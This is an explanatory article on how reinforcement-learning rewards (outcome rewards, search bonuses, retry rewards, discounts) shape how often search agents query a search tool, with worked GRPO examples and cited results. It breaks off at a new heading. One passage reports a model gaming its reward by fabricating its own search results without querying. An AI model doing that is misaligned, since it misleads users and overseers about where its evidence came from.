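# Rewarding versus penalizing the number of searches in research agent training

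## How does the number of searches enter an agent's training?

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning and calling a search tool until it gives an answer or a report. AI companies' "deep research" products work this way. Earlier search agents followed hand-written prompts or imitated recorded examples, but developers now often train them with reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this method by its feedback loop, in which the agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts toward actions that brought higher rewards.

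Every search takes time, costs money and adds text that the model must read, but an agent that searches too little falls back on its memory and gets things wrong. Published systems differ widely in how much they search. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) averaged 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task, while *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allowed its agent four actions per question. Designers have to decide whether training should reward searches, penalize them, discount the reward for long attempts, or score only the answer and cap the number of searches. The effect of each choice depends on how the reward, a single number computed after the attempt ends, changes the model's behavior.

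### The agent loop

The loop in Search-R1 is typical. The model writes some reasoning, and when it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers that the software recognizes. The software pauses the model, runs the query, pastes the top three Wikipedia passages into the text and lets the model continue. The model then either searches again or writes an answer between another pair of markers. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink, and this also counts as an action.

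A turn is one cycle of model output and tool response. A search call is one use of the search tool. Some systems send several queries in one call, so calls and queries need separate counts. A rollout is the complete attempt, from the question to the final answer.

Jin and colleagues print an example rollout of this loop. The agent must name the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. This is a two-hop question, because the agent must identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace. A model that the same team trained without a search tool guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search agent looked up the fragrance, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location before answering. The team interprets this third search as self-verification, but one could equally call it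 redundant, since the second search had already returned both the city and the state. Much of the disagreement over rewarding and penalizing searches is about how training should treat calls like this one.

### From a score to an update

Search-R1 scores each rollout with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and not on the number of searches. A program compares the answer with the reference and gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

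The oldest standard way to turn such a score into a change in the model is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. In the version that *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) sets out, one rollout contributes this step:

g = (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is the rollout, r is its reward, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces that rollout. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the model's weights to make the rollout more likely. The number in front of the gradient sets how far the weights move and whether the rollout becomes more or less likely.

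The baseline b is roughly the reward one would expect on this question. Without it, a 0/1 score gives wrong rollouts no influence, because their gradients are multiplied by zero. With a baseline of 0.5, the gradients of right rollouts are multiplied by +0.5 and those of wrong ones by −0.5. Subtracting a baseline also makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and it introduces no bias as long as b does not depend on the reward of the rollout it is subtracted from. Moonshot AI trained Kimi-Researcher mainly with REINFORCE.

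That leaves the problem of finding a good baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward, and this network is typically about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. It samples a group of G rollouts on the same question and compares them with one another. Rollout i then gets the group-relative advantage

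Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A rollout that beats its group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely. One that falls short has a negative advantage. Under an outcome reward, every token of the rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) carries the same advantage, whether it belongs to a clever query or a pointless one. GRPO also keeps a safeguard from PPO: once an update has moved a token's probability outside a set band around its old value, 20% either way in Search-R1, pushing it further in the same direction earns nothing more.

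Three properties of the formula matter for anyone who wants to add a term for searching. A constant that every rollout in the group receives drops out, because it raises the mean by the same amount. If all rewards in a group are equal, all advantages are zero and the question teaches nothing. And the division by the standard deviation rescales whatever differences remain. Four rollouts with rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the last two had failed outright. (Implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, but a constant that small barely changes this.)

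Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO on search tasks but that its reward could collapse late in training. With a group size of one, GRPO has nothing to compare against and reduces to REINFORCE. In their test on a model with 7 billion parameters, a group size of one averaged 0.410 exact match over seven question sets, compared with 0.350 for a group size of five.

### Four rollouts on one question

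For example, a model might make four attempts at a two-hop question like the one about the fragrance. Rollout A answers from memory and is wrong. Rollout B searches twice, once per hop, and is right. Rollout C searches six times and is right. Rollout D searches three times and is wrong.

| Rollout | Searches | Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
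| B | 2 | right | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| C | 6 | right | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | 3 | wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are plus or minus 1. This follows the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one less than that number changes the advantages to about plus or minus 0.87 but keeps their signs the same.

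B and C get the same advantage, so the update encourages C's four extra searches as strongly as B's two necessary ones, even though C searched three times as often to reach the same answer. D's first two searches may have been exactly right, with the mistake coming only at the end, but the update discourages them along with everything else D wrote.

A 0/1 reward can still change the number of searches, because the update favors whatever search count happens to accompany correct answers. In this group, the right rollouts average four searches and the wrong ones one and a half, so the update pushes the model toward searching more. If C had reached its limit and answered wrongly, the only right rollout would have had two searches against an average of three for the wrong ones, and the update would have pushed the model toward searching less.

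The averaging method also has a smaller effect. *DeepSeekMath* and Search-R1 average over the tokens within each rollout before they average over the group. If C's own writing is three times as long as B's, each of C's tokens gets a third of the weight. Among the failures, the same rule favors length, because each of D's tokens is penalized less than each of A's. A variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias of this sort, which according to *OR Else* can favor ever longer responses. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. Two teams can therefore both report "GRPO with an outcome reward" and still apply slightly different pressure on length.

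### Keeping retrieved text out of the update

A rollout contains both the model's own text and the passages that the search tool returned. The update should apply only to the model's own text, because learning to produce or avoid the returned passages has nothing to do with searching well. If the update covered everything, a positive advantage would train the model to produce the Wikipedia passages in B and C, and a negative one would train it not to produce the passages in D.

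The remedy is a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks each token as the model's own or as retrieved and drops the retrieved ones from the calculation. The retrieved passages still affect what the model writes next, but training neither rewards nor penalizes the model for their wording. The mask matters more when an agent searches more. Search-R1 allows up to 500 tokens of retrieved text per call, so C could contain 3,000 tokens that the model didn't write, compared with 1,000 in B.

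Jin and colleagues used PPO to train the same models with and without the mask, which restricts the update to text that the model generated. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 exact match with the mask and 0.343 without it. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less, averaging 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it, and its unmasked version scored slightly higher on two of the seven question sets. Masking has still become common practice. *Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which trained an agent on live web search, also uses it.

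### Where a designer can intervene

The number of searches can enter this process at four places.

The number of searches enters training most directly through the reward. A designer can add a bonus, either a flat amount for searching at all or an amount for each call, or subtract a penalty that grows with the number of calls. Either one changes r before the group comparison. In the example, even a tiny penalty per call would put B above C.

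A discount over steps applies to the same reward but gives earlier actions less of it. The designer multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step between an action and the end of the rollout. Early actions therefore earn less in a long rollout than in a short one. Moonshot AI applies such a factor to correct rollouts.

The turn limit determines which rollouts can happen, without changing the reward. Search-R1's published algorithm counts an answer as an action, so a budget of four covers three searches and an answer, which is what the fragrance rollout used. C could not have finished under that limit, so the model would have had no chance to learn from it.

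Finally, the choice of questions affects whether training favors searching. If the model can answer from memory, rollouts without a search score as well as the rest, so the reward doesn't favor searching. Moonshot AI therefore wrote tasks that are impossible or much slower to solve without tools, then filtered out the trivial ones. Shi and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, try each question four times, and they mixed difficulty levels to avoid groups in which every rollout scores zero. An algorithm called DAPO discards any question that a group's rollouts all get right or all get wrong.

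Most recipes involve all four settings, if only by default. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined a flat bonus in an early training stage with no discount (γ = 1), at most eight retrievals and questions sorted by difficulty. When two agents differ in how much they search, any of the four may be responsible.

### The questions

Six question sets recur in this literature, the first three for training as well as testing.

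- HotpotQA has questions that join facts from two Wikipedia articles, such as the profession that two named people share.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has comparisons and chains of relations built from Wikipedia and the Wikidata database, for example the birthplace of a film's director.
- MuSiQue links two to four single-fact questions so that each answer feeds the next, with safeguards against shortcuts.
- Bamboogle has 125 hand-written two-hop questions that a search engine did not answer directly.
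- GAIA sets tasks for a general assistant, which may involve browsing, reading attached files and calculating.
- BrowseComp requires an agent to track down obscure facts that are hard to find and easy to check.

All six end in a short answer. None of them tests whether an agent can write a long research report.

The training questions are also a weaker test of searching than they look. Shi and colleagues argue that language models can answer many HotpotQA-style questions from memory. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on documents missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many teams search during training. Adding those documents before training raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences among the four training methods they compared.

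The unanswerable questions can still do harm, even though a group in which every rollout fails produces no update. The agent trained with the Search-R1 method got 1,697 of them right at least once, presumably from memory, and on 831 of those every rollout was right. The other 866 groups mixed right and wrong answers, so they did produce updates. Because the search tool could not supply all the evidence for these questions, training reinforced whatever number of searches happened to accompany a lucky guess.

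## How much does an agent search when only the answer is rewarded?

Search-R1 is the usual reference point for outcome-only training because its reward has no term for searching. Jin and colleagues also left out the small reward for correct formatting that similar recipes include. They prompted the model to reason whenever it got new information, allowed it to search "as many times as you want" and asked for a short answer. They did not urge it to search or to check its work, since they wanted to see what the reward would produce by itself. They trained it on questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-fact questions.

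Under this recipe, a score on the answer was enough to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to search more. For the first 100 training steps, the model mostly learned to drop filler words, and its reward barely moved. After that it began to search often, and its reward rose substantially. The finished model scored 0.431 on exact match, compared with 0.304 for a standard pipeline that retrieves passages and then answers, and 0.276 for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning without a search tool.

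Zhao and colleagues measured how much searching the method produces. They retrained it with GRPO on three models, allowed up to four tool-call turns, and tested the results on five question sets. They also compared searches written between simple tags, as in Search-R1, with searches written in the Hermes format, a structured tool call that some models have already learned in earlier training.

| Model | Tool format | Search turns per question | Exact match |
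|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hermes | 1.72 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 tags | 2.13 | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hermes | 2.09 | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 tags | 2.11 | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Search-R1 tags | 1.99 | 45.5% |

These agents searched about twice per question, which is what a two-hop question needs, and stayed well below the limit. The most accurate agent used the fewest turns, but it may not have sent the fewest queries, because a Hermes call in this study could include a list of queries, while the tag format allowed only one per turn.

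The average of two searches is also less stable than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the tag format at several batch sizes (the number of questions per round of training). The agent averaged 2.98 search turns at a batch size of 64 and 2.02 at a batch size of 128, but its accuracy was 44.9% both times. Song and colleagues found something similar when they trained a Llama model with GRPO and with a variant of REINFORCE. The GRPO version retrieved more often, but average accuracy was 59.0% for one version and 58.9% for the other. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs. Still, an outcome reward scores two equally accurate agents the same no matter how much each one searches, so details unrelated to searching can determine which one training produces.

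### What the answer reward favors

A little algebra shows when an outcome reward pushes toward searching. Suppose that a share s of the rollouts on a question use the search tool and are right with probability p₁. The rest answer from memory and are right with probability p₀. The expected reward over the whole group is s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₀, so on average the searching rollouts beat it by

p₁ − [s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₀] = (1 − s)(p₁ − p₀)

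If searching raises the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.7 and half the rollouts search, those that search score on average 0.2 above the overall mean and the others 0.2 below it.

The same reasoning applies to a third search compared with stopping after two. The reward favors the extra search as long as it makes a right answer more likely. Once it makes no difference, p₁ equals p₀ and the reward favors neither searching nor stopping. A useless search lowers the expected reward only if it makes a right answer less likely, for example by using up the turn limit or filling the model's context with distracting text.

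If a model never searches (s = 0), the group contains no searching rollouts to compare with the others, so training cannot favor searching. Song and colleagues saw this with their Llama model, which answered without retrieving anything when they left out an initial training stage that rewarded searching.

### When the reward teaches too little searching

The algebra predicts little pressure to search on questions the model can answer from memory. It also predicts little pressure when the search tool cannot supply the evidence a question needs, because searching then does little to raise p₁.

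Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked 295,331 supporting documents for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, so searching was little help on the 3,321 training questions that depended on them. The agent still guessed the right answer to about half of those questions at least once, and these guesses earned the same reward as properly researched answers.

With the plain outcome reward, an agent trained on the incomplete Wikipedia searched more than one trained on a repaired copy, though one would expect it to search less. Zhao and colleagues trained both agents from Qwen3-8B and tested them on the repaired copy. The agent from the incomplete version averaged 2.23 search turns and 43.7% accuracy, while the other averaged 1.72 turns and 49.5%. Perhaps the first agent's lucky guesses tended to follow several fruitless searches, which training then reinforced. The three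 other training methods in the study, which also credit individual steps, moved toward fewer searches on the incomplete copy. The missing evidence clearly hurt accuracy, since the accuracy gap between the two Search-R1 agents shrank to 0.3 points when the team dropped the unanswerable questions from training.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) provides more direct evidence of too little searching. It catalogs faults in agents trained on outcome rewards alone. In some rollouts, the agent never searches even though the question requires outside information. In others, it repeats an identical query or writes a search that the software cannot use because a tag is missing or the query is blank. Rollouts with these faults retrieved less of the relevant evidence and gave fewer right answers than rollouts without them. The difference in accuracy is more informative, because an agent that never searches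 cannot retrieve any evidence. But this is only a correlation, since a hard question could cause both a repeated query and a wrong answer.

How the program scores answers also matters. An exact-match reward gives nothing for a nearly right answer, so on hard questions every rollout in a group may score zero, and training then has no differences to learn from. A common alternative is token F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) compared these two rewards, and a version of token F1 that adds a minimum score for correct formatting, on a 0.8-billion-parameter model. They trained the model with each reward on MuSiQue, using three random seeds. At the same training length, the model trained with the exact-match reward scored lowest with every seed,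 even on exact match.

Song and colleagues found a larger gap with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on exact match gave shorter responses than training on token F1 and lower average accuracy (39.7% compared with 60.6%), counting an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. "Outcome reward" therefore covers quite different training signals, and a poor result with exact match may come from the strict scoring rather than the lack of a reward for searching.

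### When agents make calls they don't need

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes penalizing tool calls according to the difficulty of the task, provides evidence of the opposite fault. Before designing their reward, the team examined 221 attempts at GAIA tasks by two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. These agents could search the web, open pages, run Python code and read files, so the tool-call counts include more than searches.

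A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, checked every call in each attempt and marked it as removable if the agent could have skipped it, or merged it with a neighboring call, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. By this standard, 183 of the 221 attempts (82.8%) contained at least one removable call, and those attempts averaged 5.7 removable calls each. Across all 221 attempts, 68.0% of the calls were removable.

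Ye and colleagues sort the waste into three forms. Many calls return nothing new that is relevant to the task, because the agent wanders off topic, keeps confirming a fact it already has, or splits one lookup into several. Other calls repeat an earlier call almost exactly and get almost the same result. Finally, an agent may ignore a useful clue it has found and make more calls for side searches. An attempt can contain more than one form, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

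| Form of waste | Share of the 183 attempts | Wrong answers in those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing new | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Ignored clues | 41.5% | 73.7% |

Superfluous checking, the most common form, goes with the fewest wrong answers, at 42.2%. In the paper's main test on GAIA, the same two models failed about 60% and 49% of the questions. Those were separate runs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that superfluous checking makes agents less accurate. In one such attempt, the 27-billion-parameter model needed a figure from a clinical trial record. It found the trial with its first search and opened the page with its second call, then made 13 more calls, including seven repeated searches for the same trial identifier, before answering correctly.

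An attempt by the smaller model shows the more damaging pattern. A link to a World Bank table with the needed figures appeared in the results of six steps, but the agent never opened it. Only 5 of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it hit the call limit without answering. In the main test, 15.6% of the smaller model's attempts used all 20 calls, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. Repeated calls may contribute to these failures by using up the budget, but an agent that is already stuck is also more likely to repeat itself. The error rates in the table are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

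An outcome reward doesn't account for the expense of extra calls. Even a harmless call costs money, because its result stays in the context and the model processes it again on every later turn. The smaller model received about 13,000 tokens of tool results per GAIA question but processed about 104,000 tokens of context in total.

The reliability of the 68.0% figure depends on the judge. Ye and colleagues checked the judge against a mechanical rule for near-duplicate calls, using a later batch of 7,964 labeled calls. The rule flagged 1,307 of them, and the judge had marked 99.8% of those as removable. This is good evidence that the judge labels repeated calls correctly, but those are easy to recognize. The check doesn't test judgments such as "irrelevant" or "already confirmed", which cover the most common form of waste. The judge also reads the finished attempt, so it may mark a search as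 removable because it found nothing useful, even if the search was sensible to try.

The diagnosis also doesn't isolate the effect of an outcome reward, because Ye and colleagues tested both models as released, without training them for this test. They argue that the similar rates of waste at the two sizes (85.7% of attempts for the smaller model and 80.2% for the larger) suggest that the training objective is a cause. But the two models belong to the same family, so they may share other causes.

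Zhao and colleagues' results for an agent that did learn from answers alone look better on repetition. Across 2,000 questions, 4.2% of the documents their Search-R1 agent retrieved overlapped with those from its earlier searches. When they gave the untrained model the same search histories and asked it for the next query, the overlap was 7.9%. However, the trained agent's queries retrieved 37.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's. The trained agent also made only about two searches per question, so it had far less opportunity to repeat itself than an agent working through a GAIA task.

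### How the questions set the amount of searching

If an outcome reward favors searching only when it improves the answer, the choice of training questions should change how much an agent searches. Song and colleagues tested this by varying question difficulty. They had an untrained Qwen model with a search tool attempt each question repeatedly, and they called a question difficult if the model needed more than 20 attempts to answer it correctly. The main training stage had 8,148 questions, of which 4,500 were difficult. For a second training set, they replaced the difficult questions with ones that took 10 to 20 attempts and left everything else the same.

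The agent that trained without difficult questions made fewer retrievals and wrote shorter responses. Its average accuracy over three question sets was 58.8%, compared with 60.8% for the agent that trained with them. Most of the difference came from HotpotQA, where accuracy was 61.8% without the difficult questions and 65.4% with them. On Bamboogle the difference was 1.6 points, or two of its 125 questions. The effect on accuracy is therefore small. Neither agent is a pure outcome-reward agent, because both first went through the training stage that rewards searching. But that stage was the same for both, so the difficult questions are the likely reason for the difference in retrievals.

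More varied training data had a similar effect. An agent trained on a mixture of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA retrieved more often than agents trained on either one alone. It averaged 60.6%, compared with 54.6% for the HotpotQA agent and 43.6% for the 2WikiMultihopQA agent.

A question can take more than 20 attempts because it requires a long chain of searches, because the document collection lacks the answer, or because the reference answer is wrong. Selecting questions by the number of failed attempts doesn't separate these cases, and an agent learns that more searching helps only from the first. A designer who wants more searching needs questions that the agent can solve with the search tool but would struggle to answer without it.

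Moonshot AI's tool-dependent training tasks, which it generated and checked with an automated pipeline, have this property. They call for one or more of Kimi-Researcher's three tools: a search tool that runs queries in parallel, a text browser and a tool for running code. In the algebra above, p₀ is low for these tasks, so a rollout that skips the tools rarely earns a reward.

Kimi-Researcher averaged 23 reasoning steps per task, far more than the two searches of the Search-R1 agents, though a reasoning step is not necessarily a search. The tasks alone do not explain the difference. Moonshot AI used its own model and gave it a memory system that discards unneeded documents, which lets a rollout continue for more than 50 rounds. However, the company's discount on correct rollouts discouraged long runs.

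## When does paying an agent to search help?

A model trained with an outcome reward cannot learn to search if none of its rollouts contain a search. The obvious remedy is to add a bonus for searching, but the designer then has to decide which searches qualify, whether the answer must also be right, and when to stop giving the bonus. Four published systems differ on these choices, and only one has a published comparison with an agent trained without the bonus.

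### A flat bonus for the first search

Song and colleagues paid for searching only briefly, at the start of training. Their Stage 1 used 350 questions of medium difficulty, about 4% of all their training questions. It scored each rollout as

R₁ = 0.5 · [at least one search] + 0.5 · [correct format]

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The answer does not count. Correct format means that the model puts its reasoning, its queries and a short final answer between the right markers and writes no garbled text. The model also must not write its own search results, a rule that addresses a trick the team had seen in training, where the model made up documents without sending a query.

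Stage 2 drops the bonus and scores the answer by token F1:

R₂ = 2 · IN / (PN + RN) + (0 if the format is correct, −2 if not)

PN is the number of words in the model's answer, RN is the number in the reference answer, and IN is the number they share. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" scores 2 · 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. A perfect answer in a broken format scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than a wrong answer in the correct format.

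The table shows how the four rollouts from the earlier example score under both stages, assuming that all four have the correct format and that the wrong answers share no words with the reference.

| Rollout | Searches | Answer | Stage 1 reward | Stage 1 advantage | Stage 2 reward | Stage 2 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | wrong | 0.5 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 2 | right | 1.0 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
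| C | 6 | right | 1.0 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 3 | wrong | 1.0 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |

(These are group-relative advantages. Song and colleagues mainly used a variant of REINFORCE, which would give different numbers.)

The bonus is flat, so C gets no more for six searches than it would for one. D's answer is wrong, but it scores as well as B in Stage 1 because both searched. Once every rollout in a group contains a search, they all get the same bonus, so it no longer affects how they compare. The bonus can move a model from no searches to one, but any further increase has to come from the answer reward in Stage 2.

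The finished agent searched about as much as one would expect from an answer reward alone. When Shi and colleagues ran it on four English question sets with a live search engine, it averaged between 1.9 and 2.3 queries per question, close to the two search turns that Zhao and colleagues measured for agents trained without a bonus.

### The Llama model that skipped retrieval

Song and colleagues' practical reason for Stage 1 is that their Llama model never searched without it. They mention this in one sentence, in a list of training problems, and give no table, training curve or number of runs. They don't report the same problem with their Qwen model, and other teams have trained Qwen models to search without a bonus. This is evidence that some models need help to start searching, but it doesn't show whether a bonus improves a model that already searches.

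The algebra for the outcome reward shows why such help could matter. As before, s is the share of rollouts that search, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a right answer with and without searching. If searching also earns a bonus b, the searching rollouts beat the overall average by

(1 − s)(p₁ − p₀ + b)

Early in training, searching may lower the chance of a right answer, because the model writes poor queries and gets distracted by the results. If the chance falls from p₀ = 0.3 without searching to p₁ = 0.2 with it, an outcome reward alone trains the model to search less before it has learned to search well. A search bonus of 0.5 easily outweighs that difference of 0.1.

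A bonus also makes useful training examples more common. Suppose a model searches in 2% of its rollouts and answers correctly in a fifth of those. With 16 rollouts per question, as Song and colleagues used, about 28% of groups contain at least one search that can earn the bonus, but only about 6% contain a search that led to a right answer. If the model never searches, no rollout earns the bonus and it is as useless as the outcome reward, so the prompt has to produce the first few searches.

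The Llama model may also have avoided searching because of the format penalty. Every query is another chance to misplace a marker, and in Stage 2 a format mistake costs 2 points. If e₁ is the rate of format mistakes in rollouts that search and e₀ is the rate in those that don't, searching pays only when

p₁ − p₀ > 2(e₁ − e₀)

If 25% of searching rollouts and 5% of the others contained mistakes, searching would have to raise the average answer score by more than 0.4. (Here p₁ and p₀ are average F1 scores.) Stage 1 lets the model practice the format while the penalty for a mistake is only 0.5. Without Stage 1, the Llama model faced the full penalty from the first step, so answering from memory may have been safer. Song and colleagues did not try Stage 1 without the bonus or Stage 2 with a milder penalty, so either the missing bonus or the harsher early penalty could explain their observation.

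Practicing the format first does not always work, either. In *ParaVT* (2026), a study of agents that use tools to analyze videos, the researchers first rewarded format alone and planned to add an accuracy reward once the format was stable. After 160 steps, the format score was still 0.13, with no upward trend. They suspect that the model needed the accuracy reward to learn the format. This is only a loose comparison with Stage 1, because their stage had no bonus for using the tool and the task was quite different.

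Developers can also teach tool calls by imitation, without a bonus. Song and colleagues tried replacing reinforcement learning entirely with imitation, training their Qwen model on 4,768 good solutions, 4,268 of which included retrieval. The model averaged 50.1% over three question sets, compared with 60.6% for the version trained by reinforcement learning, and it tended to rely on incorrect internal knowledge. Imitation can also come before reinforcement learning, so that the model can already call the tool when the rewards begin.

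### A bonus only when memory fails

Shi and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter DeepDiver agents on about 5,500 example responses from DeepSeek-R1, then used GRPO on 5,000 questions from WebPuzzle, a set they built from Wikipedia and ordinary web pages. One question is what an adult 125 cm tall would pay for a Halloween night ticket at a theme park in Shenzhen. The agents made 14 attempts at each question, each with up to seven rounds of searching and one to five queries per round.

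A rollout earned a bonus of 1.0, on top of the usual rewards for format and accuracy, if it searched and answered correctly and every rollout on the same question that did not search was wrong. The bonus is meant to encourage searching only on questions that the model cannot answer from memory.

The example group meets these conditions. A is the only rollout without a search, and it is wrong, while B and C searched and are right. Leaving format aside, B and C each receive a reward of 2 with the bonus, and A and D receive 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are −1, +1, +1 and −1, the same as without the bonus.

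The same is true whenever the bonus applies. Its conditions hold only when every right rollout in the group searched, so the bonus goes to all of the right rollouts and none of the wrong ones. It doubles the gap between them, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which has also doubled. Under the formulas Shi and colleagues publish, the bonus can change the update only by giving accuracy more weight relative to format. In a version of GRPO without the division, it would give more weight to questions that require searching, but it would still favor searching only in groups where the accuracy reward already did.

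Both agents nevertheless searched more and became more accurate during reinforcement learning. The table gives their results on the 275 WebPuzzle test questions.

| Model | Training | Search rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | None, prompted to search | 3.80 | 20.4% |
| Pangu-7B | Imitation | 1.84 | 30.3% |
| Pangu-7B | Imitation on more questions | 1.77 | 30.7% |
| Pangu-7B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 2.89 | 38.1% |
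| Qwen2.5-7B | None, prompted to search | 2.24 | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation | 1.85 | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation on more questions | 1.75 | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 2.51 | 37.6% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to more intensive searching, but the first row is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that claim. The untrained Pangu model searched more than any of the trained ones but was about half as accurate as the best. What an agent searches for and how it uses the results must matter a great deal.

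The models in the rows for imitation on more questions serve as a control. They also trained on the questions that the final agents saw during reinforcement learning, but they learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses instead of their own attempts. They barely improved, so the final agents' gain came from something other than the questions in the reinforcement learning stage, which combined an accuracy reward, a live search engine and the bonus.

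Shi and colleagues published no run without the bonus, and none that trained the same agent on Wikipedia alone, so we don't know how much each part contributed. They did compare two versions of the program that grades answers. For the first 80 training steps, the grader accepted any answer that another language model rated at least 6 out of 10. Progress then stalled, with the Qwen agent at 29.1% accuracy, and the team switched to a stricter grader that required two positive judgments out of three. By step 120, accuracy had risen to 37.6%, while an agent that kept the lenient grader hardly improved. Most of the gain over imitation therefore came after the change of grader. If the bonus applied throughout, as the paper's description suggests, it did little in the first 80 steps.

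The agents also did extra searching on easier questions. On a set of simpler factual questions, the Pangu agent went from 1.37 rounds to 2.61, and its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 83.7%. On WebPuzzle, the Qwen agent used 2.34 rounds on easy and medium questions and 2.60 on the hardest ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their agent searches too much on simple tasks. All of their results concern short answers, except for one test on long-form writing.

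Shi and colleagues compared DeepDiver with Song and colleagues' older agent, which searches less. On an English translation of WebPuzzle, the Qwen version of DeepDiver sent 14.7 queries per question and scored 26.1%, while the older agent sent 1.9 and scored 13.7%. On HotpotQA, DeepDiver sent 10.4 queries and scored 58.4%, while the older agent sent 2.3 and scored 57.9%. These accuracies are averages over three automatic judges whose scores differ sharply. On HotpotQA, DeepDiver scored 7.6 points higher than the older agent under Shi and colleagues' own judge, but 10.7 points lower under the judge from Song and colleagues' work. On WebPuzzle, DeepDiver scored higher under all three. More searching may therefore help on open-web questions and make little difference on HotpotQA, but the two agents differ in too many ways to attribute either result to a search bonus.

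### A bonus for trying again

Dao and Le (2025), in *ReZero*, aimed their bonus at agents that give up after one bad search. They pay for every search after the first, provided that the rollout ends with a complete answer between the answer markers. The answer may be wrong. Dao and Le describe this reward only in words, but in symbols it amounts to

r_retry = [complete answer] · (w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ)

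where n is the number of searches and wₖ is the positive amount that the k-th search earns. The paper gives no values for these amounts and says only that they could shrink with each retry.

Unlike a flat bonus, a per-retry bonus distinguishes between B and C. Suppose each retry earns 0.1, a right answer earns 1, and the other rewards are equal. Then A gets 0, B gets 1.1, C gets 1.5 and D gets 0.2. C's advantage is +1.29 and B's is +0.64, so the update reinforces C, which searched six times, twice as strongly as B, which found the same answer in two searches. The bonus is the same whether the extra searches are sensible second attempts or useless queries.

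Dao and Le compared two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO. Both received rewards for answering correctly, using the correct format and retrieving the passage that contained the answer, and one also received the retry reward. The questions came from documents about the Apollo 3 mission, which the team split into 341 passages, holding out 32 for testing. During training, they degraded some of the search results, so a first search failed more often than it would with a reliable tool.

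| | Without retry reward | With retry reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 25.00% (step 350) | 46.88% (step 250) |
| Accuracy at 0% by | step 700 | step 450 |

The best scores correspond to 8 and 15 right answers on a test of 32 questions. By a standard approximate test, two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because Dao and Le picked the best point on each curve using the same test questions and show only one training run per version. Both models then fell to 0%, and the one with the retry reward did so sooner. Dao and Le suggest overfitting, instability in GRPO or a poor balance among the rewards as possible causes.

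The paper also does not report how often either model searched, so the retry reward may have taught the model to reword failed queries, as intended, or it may have sped up learning in some other way. Dao and Le call for an analysis of the retries and for tests on other data. The base model also judged which answers were correct, so a wrong answer could earn a reward if it was misjudged. *ReZero* is a reason to test a retry reward on a larger scale, but it does not establish that one works.

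### A temporary bonus for delegating

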